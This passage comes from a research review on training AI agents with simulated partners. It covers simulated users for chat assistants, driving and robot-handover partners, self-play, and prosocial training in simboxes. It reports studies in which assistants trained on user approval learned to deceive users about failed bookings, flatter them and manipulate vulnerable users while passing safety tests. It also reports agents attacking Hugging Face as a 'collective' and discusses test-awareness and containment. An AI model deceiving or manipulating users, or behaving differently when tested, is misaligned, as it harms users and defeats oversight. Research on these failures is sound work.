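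In the human study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Average satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the original model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. These percentages are consistent with 58 people using CollabLLM and 61 using the original model. With groups of those sizes, the difference in engagement would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.02) and the difference in "very good" ratings borderline (*p* ≈ 0.05).

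The role-playing instructions do not explain why CollabLLM succeeded, because Suh and colleagues adapted theirs from the same project. Nor does the kind of writing, since both studies asked people for blog posts, creative pieces and personal statements. Several other differences might matter:

- **The reward.** CollabLLM earned points directly for being interactive and concise, and for reaching a known result. Such a reward might teach useful habits even with an unrealistic user. The judges in the later study scored only how helpful the assistant was.
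- **The simulated user's aim.** For document tasks, GPT-4o-mini had a complete reference document to work towards instead of a short summary, so it could give more specific feedback.
- **The assistant.** CollabLLM started from a larger model. Its early training also used replies by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chosen for their high rewards. In simulated document tasks, imitating those replies raised interactivity from 46 to 68 out of 100, nearly half of the total rise to 92.
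- **The comparison.** CollabLLM's users judged a whole conversation and a finished document. Participants in the later study compared individual replies, and someone who sees a question next to a finished draft may well choose the draft.

The reward and the stronger model's replies seem the most likely explanations. The form of the comparison can't fully explain the result, because people comparing individual replies noticed the benefit of training with a fine-tuned user. Instructing the Llama model to be proactive was not enough on its own. It asked more questions, but people complained that it repeated them, and they took longer with it than with the original model.

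Wu and colleagues did not train an assistant with a fine-tuned simulated user, so their study cannot show whether a more lifelike user would have improved CollabLLM further. It does show that training with role-playing users can produce an assistant that people prefer to the original.

### Simulated users built to be difficult

If role-playing users are too cooperative, a developer can train a simulated user to be difficult. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) did this with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The models first learned from real conversations to write users' messages. They then learned to write a private thought before each message by training on ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people explain why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's reply.

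The researchers also identified 13 difficult user behaviours in ThoughtTrace, such as judging an answer by unstated criteria, repeatedly changing what would count as success, and refusing to clarify a request. The simulated user practised these in customer-support conversations, where its behaviour had to fit the facts of the case. For example, it could withhold an order number only if the customer in the scenario had one. It was rewarded for showing the behaviour naturally, at a suitable moment and without losing track of the task, and penalised for describing the behaviour instead of acting it out.

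Phan and colleagues then trained two agents on a set of interactive tasks, one with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with the larger MIMESIS model. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent. The difference ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

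A further method uses MIMESIS's private thoughts to coach the agent. After each conversation, another model reads the simulated user's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent then rereads the original reply with this note in view. Training reinforces each token of the reply with the weight

*g = σ( β · (log p(token with note) − log p(token without note)) )*

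where *p* is the probability that the agent gives to the token, *β* sets how strongly the note counts, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Words that look better in the light of the note get more weight. The finished agent never sees any notes. Coaching raised the average score to 31.1, again with gains for all nine simulated users.

This is a broader test than pairing the agent with its own training partner, but it involved no people. Some of the nine were also related to MIMESIS. Osim, for example, was trained on the same set of simulation tasks, though the gain with Osim was no larger than with several general models. The comparison with GPT-5.5 does not show that the 13 difficult behaviours caused the difference, because MIMESIS was also trained on real conversations and people's reported thoughts.

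### Simulated users that criticise

Real users often object when an assistant gets something wrong, and their objections could serve as a training signal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes simulated users that write a private assessment before each message, consisting of a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a decision to criticise, praise or carry on. The training data came from WildChat, which does not record what users were thinking, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the assessments from the conversations. It marked about 14% of them as critical and about 1% as praise.

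The resulting simulated users criticised assistants at more realistic moments than role-playing users of the same size when they had 4 or 12 billion parameters, but did slightly worse at 27 billion. Ordinary fine-tuned users, which write no private assessments, did a little better than the new ones at every size. A role-playing Gemini scored best, but that comparison is partly circular because Gemini also supplied the correct answers and judged the replies. A separate set of 909 conversations rated by people provides better evidence. The ratings of the new user with 4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing user from the same model family. For the largest models, the difference was not significant.

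The paper then used the 4-billion-parameter simulated users to train an assistant, taking the reward either from a separate judge or from the simulated user's own ratings. These are the results on WildBench:

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Judge | 40.6% |
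| Fine-tuned with private assessments | Judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with private assessments | Own ratings | 41.4% |

Dropping the separate judge cut the computation by more than half without lowering the score. The choice of simulated user made little difference. With a judge supplying the reward, replacing the role-playing user with an ordinary fine-tuned one added only 0.8 points. When Suh and colleagues made a similar change, with the same initial assistant and real opening messages in both cases, the score rose by 5.1 points.

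The two studies used different judges, and the newer one used much smaller models to simulate users. The benefit shrank so much between the two set-ups that it is hard to rely on. The newer study tested its assistants on WildBench instead of with people. Of the four projects described so far, only CollabLLM and the comparison by Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people.

### When a human weakness becomes a target

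Making a simulated user more human-like can also teach an assistant to take advantage of people. If the simulated user has a weakness that real people share, whatever the assistant learns to do to exploit it will also work on them. Exploiting a simulator's mistakes, such as the cloned cook's tendency to step aside too readily, doesn't work on real people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to earn approval from simulated users. In each round, the assistant talked to these users, the program labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down, and training made the assistant behave more as it had in the approved ones. The researchers repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

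They created four situations in which approval and the user's interests could diverge:

- Users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with bookings, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
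- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks so that they would go ahead, because the simulation then gave them a good experience and they rated the assistant more highly.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme those views were.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well in almost every situation. In the therapy conversations, the assistant learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users, while giving the others appropriate advice.

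A simple calculation shows why such targeting can pay. Suppose manipulation raises the rating by *g* with vulnerable users and lowers it by *l* with everyone else. An assistant that manipulates everybody gains on average only if

*0.02g > 0.98l,* or *g > 49l.*

An assistant that can tell the two groups apart gains 0.02*g* and loses nothing, so manipulation benefits it whenever *g* is above zero. The harm could easily go unnoticed in average ratings and spot checks, since 98 conversations in 100 look normal.

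In some respects, the simulated users were not realistic enough to establish this danger. Another language model had written hints into the vulnerable users' backgrounds that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so the assistant may have identified them more easily than it would such people in real life. Williams and colleagues also call the advice situation unrealistic, because harmful choices there turned out well for the user. The booking situation is more convincing, because anyone who cannot see the error can fall for a false confirmation.

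Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the assistant's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other language models to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes led the assistant to subtler forms of manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative assistants from the original model.

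The risk depends largely on where the reward comes from. In the procedure used by Suh and colleagues, the simulated user reacts to the assistant, but separate judges who know the user's aim assign the score. Flattering the user therefore doesn't raise the assistant's score unless it also impresses the judges. The ratings in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* are closer to the approval that Williams and colleagues used. For realism, the simulated user's private thoughts consider only what an ordinary user could notice. If such a simulated user were used to train a booking assistant, it might rate a believable lie five out of five. Realism would then make the rating a worse reward, though the paper did not test for this.

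A separate judge can also discourage deception directly. The same paper cites later work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who had a language model score each turn of a conversation to make an assistant less deceptive. For the booking assistant, the judge would have to see the failed booking as well as the conversation, or the same lie could fool it.

Removing human weaknesses from simulated users would not be a good solution. If simulated users are never gullible or dependent, the assistant gets no practice in treating such people well, and its developer has no chance to notice if it treats them badly. Manipulation might then appear only after release, if the developer later trains the assistant on real users' ratings.

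## Realism and usefulness in driving and robot training

Behavioural fidelity and training utility are different properties of a simulated partner, and fidelity is much easier to measure. Measuring fidelity requires only recordings of people, whereas measuring utility requires training an agent and testing it with its intended partners. Developers may therefore pick the most lifelike partner and assume that it will train the best agent. Choosing a model by one standard and using it for another purpose can lead to objective mismatch. Lambert and colleagues introduced this term in 2020 while studying agents that learn with a predictive model of their surroundings, where more accurate predictions do not always lead to better control.

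A driver model can have a lower average error than another and still be worse for training a self-driving car. Suppose real drivers cruise 99% of the time and brake hard 1% of the time. Model A predicts their position to within 0.1 metres when they cruise but is 20 metres out when they brake. Model B is always 1 metre out. The average error is about 0.3 metres for Model A and 1 metre for Model B, but a car trained with Model A may learn to drive in a way that makes it hit the car in front when that car brakes hard.

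Robots that learn what people want face a similar problem. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) showed that common ways of scoring a learned reward can fail to measure how well the robot behaves.

### Fourteen models of people

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, used two simulated tasks to test whether measures of likeness can identify good training partners for robots. In the driving task, a car drives among other vehicles on a three-lane motorway for 30 seconds and earns rewards for driving fast, keeping right and not crashing. In the handover task, a robot hand must reach the hand of a person who is passing it an object. The simulation reduces both hands to points in space and rewards the robot for closing the distance between them.

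The researchers built eight driver models for the motorway, using drone recordings of German traffic for all but the random ones:

- Gipps, Krauß and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) are scripted drivers. Each has its own formula for keeping a safe speed or distance, with some of its numbers fitted to the recordings.
- Three neural networks learned to imitate the recorded drivers. The plain network gives one action for each situation, the mixture network gives probabilities over several kinds of action, and the attention network also considers the recent past.
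- Two random drivers pick a new acceleration at every step, both lengthways and sideways. One of them swerves more widely than the other.

The IDM shows how much a short script can express. Its acceleration is

*a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s/d)²]*

where *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v₀* the speed the driver prefers, *d* the gap to the car in front and *s* the gap the driver wants. Suppose a driver who prefers 33 metres per second is doing 30, wants a gap of 47 metres and has one of 94. With *a* at 0.73, the car barely accelerates. If the car in front is 10 metres per second slower, the wanted gap grows to about 183 metres, and the driver brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

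All three scripted drivers change lanes by the same rule, MOBIL, which allows for consideration towards others. The driver moves over only if nobody in the new lane would have to brake too hard and if

*own gain + p · (other drivers' gain) ≥ threshold*

where gains are changes in acceleration and *p* is a "politeness factor". With a threshold of 0.1, a driver who would gain 0.5 and cost others 1.0 moves over if *p* is 0.25 but stays put if *p* is 0.5.

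For the handover task, the researchers built six models from recordings of 12 pairs of people. Two move the hand along a simple path, either a straight line or part of an ellipse. A third, a movement-primitive model, learns typical shapes of hand movement. These three ignore what the robot does, and the other three are neural networks that react to it.

The researchers fitted each model twice, to separate sets of recordings, and used one version for training and the other for testing. They trained robot policies with each model and tested every policy with all the models for the same task. Each policy's average reward over these tests measured how useful its training partner had been.

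### Choosing a partner by its likeness

To judge a measure of likeness, Jiang and colleagues look at the model it rates as most human-like and calculate

*regret = (best reward − reward from the chosen model) / (best reward − worst reward).*

This regret is different from the one GOAT uses to search for cooking partners. Suppose three models train policies that earn 30, 24 and 20. A measure that selects the model whose policy earned 24 has a regret of (30 − 24)/(30 − 20) = 0.6. A regret of 0 means the measure selected the best training partner, and 1 means it selected the worst.

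One measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and simulated behaviour, averaged over features such as speed and distance to the car in front. It gave the following results for the driver models:

| Driver model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Average divergence from real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.1% | 0% | 0.31 |
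| Plain network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Mixture network | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random driver | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random driver, wider swerves | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

By this measure, drivers who steer at random are more human-like than scripted drivers who hardly ever crash. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises a model for omitting things that people do, and random drivers omit very little. For example, the difference in speed between a car and the one in front had a standard deviation of 14.1 metres per second in the recordings, 14.7 with the random driver and 1.8 with the IDM. The measure scores each feature separately and does not account for whether the car stays on the road.

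Despite this, selecting the model with the lowest average divergence gave the best training partner for driving, the plain network, with a regret of 0.00. In the handover task, the same method selected the movement-primitive model, which was the worst training partner of the six, with a regret of 1.00. The mixture network's average divergence was four times as high, but judging by the regret scores, it trained the best handover policy or one almost as good. The movement-primitive model does not react to the robot, but this does not explain the difference, because the ellipse model does not react either and seems to have had a regret of only about 0.07.

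The other measures compare whole movements after a program has compressed each one into a few numbers. Selecting by Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of real and simulated movements, gave the worst handover model in all 14 settings the researchers tried. Density, which counts how many simulated movements lie close to real ones, never had a regret above 0.07 in the handover task. But with one compression method in the driving task, its regret was 0.01 with two numbers per movement, 0.85 with three and 0.01 with four. A developer could not know which setting to trust without training and testing the policies.

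Jiang and colleagues also compare each measure with "random selection", but they calculate this baseline by averaging the regret of all the measures. Choosing a model at random might give higher or lower regret, so their comparison does not show which measures do better than chance.

### Why dangerous drivers made good partners

The scores imply regrets of about 0, 0.01 and 0.2 for the three neural networks, compared with about 0.4 for Krauß and 0.85 for Gipps. The drivers that crashed often were therefore better training partners than at least two of the orderly ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult traffic makes a policy more robust, as long as the traffic still has some structure. A car can learn to keep its distance from a driver who follows the road and sometimes cuts in, but it can learn much less from one who moves at random.

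The researchers describe the policies trained with random drivers as poor, which fits this explanation. However, training with the milder random driver seems to have led to a regret of about 0.45, which is worse than training with any of the networks but better than training with Gipps. The choice of test partners probably helped. Five of the eight drove dangerously, including two random drivers, so the average reward favours policies trained with bad drivers. A different mix of test partners could change the ranking.

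One result does not depend on this average. When tested with the IDM, the policy trained with the IDM earned 26.9, less than the policies trained with Gipps, Krauß and all three networks. No policy can beat the best response to a partner when playing with that partner, but training does not always find the best response. Each policy trained for only 40,000 timesteps, compared with a billion for the cooking agents of Strouse and colleagues, and longer training might have closed the gap. The IDM used for testing also had slightly different parameters from the one used for training. Training in dangerous traffic cannot fully explain the result, since Gipps and Krauß are as orderly as the IDM.

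The pattern was less apparent in the handover task. The giver and the robot share the goal of bringing their hands together, so the robot gains less from learning to protect itself against a difficult partner.

This study is good evidence that relying on common measures of likeness can lead to the wrong choice of training partner for a given set of tests. It is much weaker evidence about which partner would prepare a robot for people, because every test partner was a model and no people took part. A robot trained with crash-prone drivers might be too timid around real drivers. Tests with people are feasible, at least for handovers. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), 20 new participants worked with a robot that adjusted the time and place of each handover to their upper-body movements.

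### Learning to drive without recordings of people

A driving policy can also learn from copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without recordings of human driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map, all controlled by a single neural network. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that it cost under $5 per million kilometres, or at most about $8,000 in total.

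Each road user has its own destination, vehicle type and reward. Each earns points for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and loses points for collisions, harsh acceleration and ignoring red lights or stop signs. The weights of these items are set at random for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others jump red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No road user can see another's weights or destination, so the policy has to cope with all these styles. Although the method is self-play, it has much in common with training in a varied population.

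Gigaflow uses no human data, but its designers supplied human knowledge by writing traffic rules into the reward and giving the agents maps with lanes. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulation, agents needed 20 recorded actions to learn which side of the road to use, whereas in Gigaflow the lanes and the reward for following them determine the side.

The policy beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On the benchmark made from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five of them. In most of the others, a simulated driver swerved into its car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

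The paper describes these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers", which is misleading. Scripted drivers controlled the traffic on one benchmark, and versions of the IDM controlled it on the other two. On the Waymo benchmark, the other cars followed the paths of real drivers, but the IDM controlled how they moved along them. The tests therefore show that the policy can handle real roads and scripted traffic it never trained with, but not that it can coordinate with people.

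In a longer test, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in the test was a copy of the policy with its reward set to favour safety. This is like testing a cooking agent with a copy of itself, which Carroll and colleagues found can greatly overstate how well the agent does with people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation.

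Later work has had mixed success with this approach. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results using other software and a modified training process, with the goal of driving in the city of Tartu, but its policies performed worse than Gigaflow's. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extended self-play to policies that drive from sensor input. On a benchmark with realistic images, its policy scored 3.1 points higher than one trained without self-play and 14.6 points higher than one trained by behaviour cloning.

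### Adding a little human driving

Self-play can also include a penalty for driving unlike people, an approach called human-regularised self-play. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) used this method to make policies more human-like and better at coordinating with replayed human drivers. However, the simulator was slow, and training took five days to cover only 200 traffic scenarios and 140 million timesteps.

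Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion timesteps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The method has two stages:

1. Behaviour cloning fits a model to a small sample of recorded driving, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. A new policy learns by self-play. It earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also adds the penalty *λ · D(H‖π)*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *H* is the frozen human model, *π* is the policy and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

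The penalty applies in the situations that the policy's own actions lead to, which may differ from those in the recordings. It is largest when the policy rules out an action that the human model would take.

The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenarios where the other road users replayed recorded movements. They counted at-fault collisions separately, because a replayed car can't brake and may hit the policy's car from behind. They also tested each policy with copies of itself. For comparison, they included SMART, a model trained mainly by imitation.

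| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Successful trips in replayed traffic | Collisions with copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 65.4% | 6.1% |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 96.7% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 96.8% | 0.2% |
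| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 97.3% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little. At ten timesteps a second, half an hour is about 18,000 timesteps, roughly as many as Carroll and colleagues recorded for each kitchen. Despite the fall in collisions, the share of trips that reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed. The policy trained with half an hour of data left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone, which offset much of the reduction in collisions.

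The collisions also became less severe. With self-play alone, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a policy trained with the penalty. In absolute numbers, that was about 50 severe collisions against one. This was partly because the policy trained with the penalty drove more slowly, taking 64 timesteps per trip instead of 38. It also kept a greater distance, cut in less and gave way at junctions. A developer could achieve some of this by adding a speed penalty to the reward, but would have to know in advance what to penalise.

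The experiment also shows that a more human-like driver is not necessarily a better one. SMART scored highest on a standard measure of realism, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the policy with half an hour of human data and 0.680 for self-play alone. But SMART had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with half an hour of data. These results compare the three as drivers, not as training partners.

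Cornelisse and colleagues compared training partners by training some policies against replayed human drivers instead of copies of the policy. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% with replayed traffic, but 0.8% to 1.2% with copies of themselves. Training with recorded drivers therefore prepared policies better for recorded traffic but worse for traffic that reacts, as real drivers do.

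The method takes more from real traffic than the "half an hour" figure suggests. Its training scenarios use the road layouts, starting positions and destinations in Waymo's recordings, and none of these count towards the half hour. The paper treats the driving sample as human driving, but it comes from the self-driving car in each recording. If software was in control some of the time, part of the sample shows careful driving by software rather than human driving.

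No person took part in this study either. The test partners were replays, scripted drivers and copies, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results would carry over to real roads. In the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of these collisions were practically impossible to avoid.

Other researchers disagree about whether to use human driving in self-play at all. *SPACeR* (2025) goes further than Cornelisse and Vinitsky and guides self-play with a large model of human driving, on the grounds that a policy that only maximises reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that penalising departures from human driving keeps the policy from exploring beyond the recordings. *SHRED* (2026) also trains without recordings, but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards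 and ways of moving. A test with human drivers could help settle this dispute, because people may find a policy's departures from the recordings helpful or confusing.

### Why traffic may need less human data than conversation

Naous and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of conversations to train a simulated user, while half an hour of driving data was enough to change how a self-play policy drives. These amounts are not directly comparable, because the simulated user had to learn to write like users from the conversations, whereas the driving data only adjusted a policy that had learned mainly by self-play. Still, there are good reasons to expect simulating traffic to need less data than simulating conversation.

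Many of the conventions that matter on the road are public. Traffic law sets which side to drive on and what a red light means, so a developer can write these rules into the reward, but there are no comparable rules for how many questions a user will tolerate.

Physical limits also narrow the range of behaviour. A car can't move sideways or stop instantly, and even a driver who behaves oddly produces situations that could occur on a real road, whereas an untrained language model produces random text.

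A computer can also detect a collision without human judgement, and almost every driver wants to avoid one. Self-play can therefore teach a policy to avoid collisions even if its partners don't behave like people. An AI assistant's reward, however, usually depends on the judgement of a person or of a model that learned from people.

None of this covers informal driving conventions, such as how large a gap to leave, who goes first through a narrow space and when to let someone in. The policies trained with a little human data differed from those trained by pure self-play mainly in such conventions. Local habits may require more data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) proposes adapting a policy to a new city by self-play on the city's map, but a map doesn't show how readily local drivers give way.

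People may also treat self-driving cars differently from human drivers, as Karpus and colleagues' results for the game of Chicken tentatively suggest. If drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, some may pull out in front of them more often. This behaviour would not appear in recordings of people driving among other people, or in self-play with a reward that treats every road user alike.

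## Teaching prosocial behaviour, and tests on real groups

An AI system can coordinate well with people without caring what happens to them. A self-driving car that keeps its distance only because it loses points for collisions would stop doing so if the penalty were removed. Some researchers hope to train systems to benefit others even when this leaves the systems worse off, and to train them among simulated agents, where early selfishness cannot hurt people. Here, an agent has concern for another party if it gives weight to that party's outcome even when it gains nothing by doing so.

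There is a simple argument for doubting that such concern would extend to people:

1. Training attaches an agent's concern to the features of other agents that went along with reward.
2. Simulated agents and people differ in some of those features.
3. Concern learned among simulated agents may therefore not carry over to people.

Suppose an agent in a survival game earns points whenever another player's health bar rises. It might come to care about the other players, about health bars, or about anything that looks like itself. All three produce the same behaviour in the game, so its developer cannot tell which one the agent has learned. People have no health bars and look nothing like game characters, so only concern for the other players has much chance of extending to them.

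The first premise is hard to deny, because an agent cannot learn to tell apart features that always occur together in training. But a developer can separate them, for example by hiding the health bars of some players and changing the appearance of others. This is the same remedy as varying the kitchen in Overcooked. The second premise depends on which features the agent's concern attaches to. A simulated partner can share some important features with people, such as having goals that others can help or obstruct. If the agent's concern attaches to those features, its training partners don't have to look or talk like people.

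The argument also assumes that the agent learned concern in the first place, which its behaviour in training may not show.

### Cooperation without concern

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how an agent can learn to cooperate for purely selfish reasons. Suppose these are the payoffs in each round, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
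| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

After every round there is a probability *d* of another one. One kind of partner retaliates for good, which means that it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects in every later round. An agent that always cooperates with this partner expects a total of

*3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).*

An agent that always defects gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if

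*3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),* which simplifies to *d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.*

Another kind of partner cannot retaliate and cooperates whatever happens. The agent then earns 5 per round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so cooperation never pays, however likely another round is. If *d* is 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average and the agent's expected totals are:

| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
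|---|---|---|
| Retaliates for good | 15 | 9 |
| Cannot retaliate | 15 | 25 |

An agent that trains only with partners as powerful as itself can therefore learn to reciprocate without learning to care about them. Making the partners more human-like doesn't help, because the agent can learn the same thing from a perfect copy of a person who can retaliate. The difference between reciprocating and caring matters when people are the weaker party. In Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, for example, the users could not see that the assistant was lying to them, so they had no reason to punish it.

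Adding powerless partners to the training is not enough either, unless the developer also changes the reward. If the agent's reward is its own payoff plus *α* times its partner's, it gets 3 + 3*α* per round for cooperating with a powerless partner and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates if *α* is at least 2/3. However, an agent with an *α* of 2/3 is easy to exploit. With a partner who always defects, it gets 5*α*, or about 3.3, for cooperating and 1 + *α*, or about 1.7, for defecting, so it keeps cooperating even though its own payoff is 0 and its partner's is 5.

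Some results with language models fit this picture of reciprocity without concern. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports experiments in which recent models consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. But in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 almost never defected first. The comparison is loose because the two sets of experiments differ in more than the number of rounds. The Cooperative AI Foundation also notes that instructions or fine-tuning can make models more prosocial when developers and users choose to apply them.

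Agents can also behave prosocially towards one another while harming outsiders. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue objectives together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026). In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They divided up the work, called themselves a "collective", and in some cases made sacrifices for it. This single incident cannot show that training together caused the behaviour.

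### Raising altruists in a sealed world

Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes training agents to care about "external agency" in general, which includes people as well as other simulated agents. The agents would grow up in sealed simulations, or "simboxes", with roughly human bodies and a culture of their own, and would believe themselves human in a broad sense. Their training partners would therefore be human-like, but the concern the agents are meant to learn would not depend on others being human.

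The agents would become altruistic in stages:

1. An agent begins with a selfish drive for empowerment, which is roughly the ability to influence its own future. This drive gets it to explore and learn.
2. It learns to predict the agents around it, and to do this well it has to represent their goals.
3. A simple built-in detector locates the part of the agent's neural network that represents those goals and connects it to the agent's own motivation. Cannell thinks that brains evolved something similar. Developers could obtain the detector by finding the relevant part in earlier agents and reusing it.
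4. The agent's motivation gradually shifts from its own empowerment to that of others.

An agent's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between its actions and what it later observes. Suppose a person stands in front of four unlocked doors to four different rooms. The person's empowerment over the next step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If three of the doors are locked, it is zero. An agent that tries to increase this person's empowerment would unlock the doors, and it wouldn't need to know which room the person wants. Cannell considers this safer than serving people's specific goals, which might change as the agent becomes more capable. But more options are not always better for a person. A gambler who asks a friend to lock the door to the casino loses some empowerment and may be better off.

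Cannell's final test removes the threat of retaliation. At the end of the simulation, one agent gains enormous powers. It can either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or leave them dead and keep permanent power over the world. Nobody is left to punish it, so reciprocity gives it no reason to revive them. Human judges score what it does, but the agents never receive the scores and so cannot learn to please the judges.

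The test works only if the agents don't suspect they are being tested. Cannell worries more about religion than about agents hacking their way out of the simulation, because an agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour proves little. The designers would have to create worlds whose inhabitants hold no such beliefs. They would also replace technology with magic, so that the agents could show inventiveness without learning what a computer is.

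This ignorance makes it harder to apply the results outside the simulation. The strongest current AI systems are language models that learn from human text, which contains a great deal about computers, simulations and tests. An agent that knows none of this differs from the one a developer would release. Cannell answers that simboxes evaluate an agent's architecture (the design of its network and learning method) more than the individual agent. But Cannell also holds that a mind depends mostly on the environment in which it learns. If so, an architecture that produces altruists in a world of magic could fail to produce them when it learns from the internet.

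Containment is another difficulty. In the discussion of *LOVE in a simbox*, a review of the proposal, one commenter warns against relying on limited computing power to keep agents weak, because an AI that programs better than people might fit more intelligence into the same hardware. The commenter would rather deliberately limit the agents' abilities and learning speed. That might make the simulation safer, but testing weaker agents is a less reliable way to predict how stronger ones would use their power.

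The test also raises a moral objection, because it depends on agents that resemble people in their goals and upbringing, and the closer the resemblance, the more likely it is that harming them is wrong. Many of them would live in harsh worlds, and some would die because another agent failed the test. Cannell accepts that developers would owe such agents something, and suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible and storing the agents so that somebody can revive them later. Storing 10 terabytes, about what one agent might need, cost roughly $100 a year in 2022. But Cannell gives these duties less weight than the danger that an unaligned AI would pose to humanity. Storage also wouldn't reduce an agent's suffering during its life, and later generations may not keep the promise to revive it.

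Cannell's post proposes a design but reports no trials of it. Its most useful idea here is the final test, which a developer could try on a much smaller scale with agents that are nothing like people.

### One theory for cells, animals and people

Emmett Shear, who founded the company Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, told Core Memory that he and his colleagues believe the same principles govern alignment in ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body. If they are right, differences between simulated agents and people might matter little, because researchers could discover the principles with simple agents and then apply them to people.

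Softmax calls its approach "organic alignment". Its *Align to flourish* describes this as a process in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. Muscle and liver cells, for example, do different jobs but both serve the body. Softmax plans to use reinforcement learning to train small groups of agents in simple game worlds until each group behaves like a single, more capable agent. These larger agents would then learn to align with each other, and the process would repeat until the agents could align with people.

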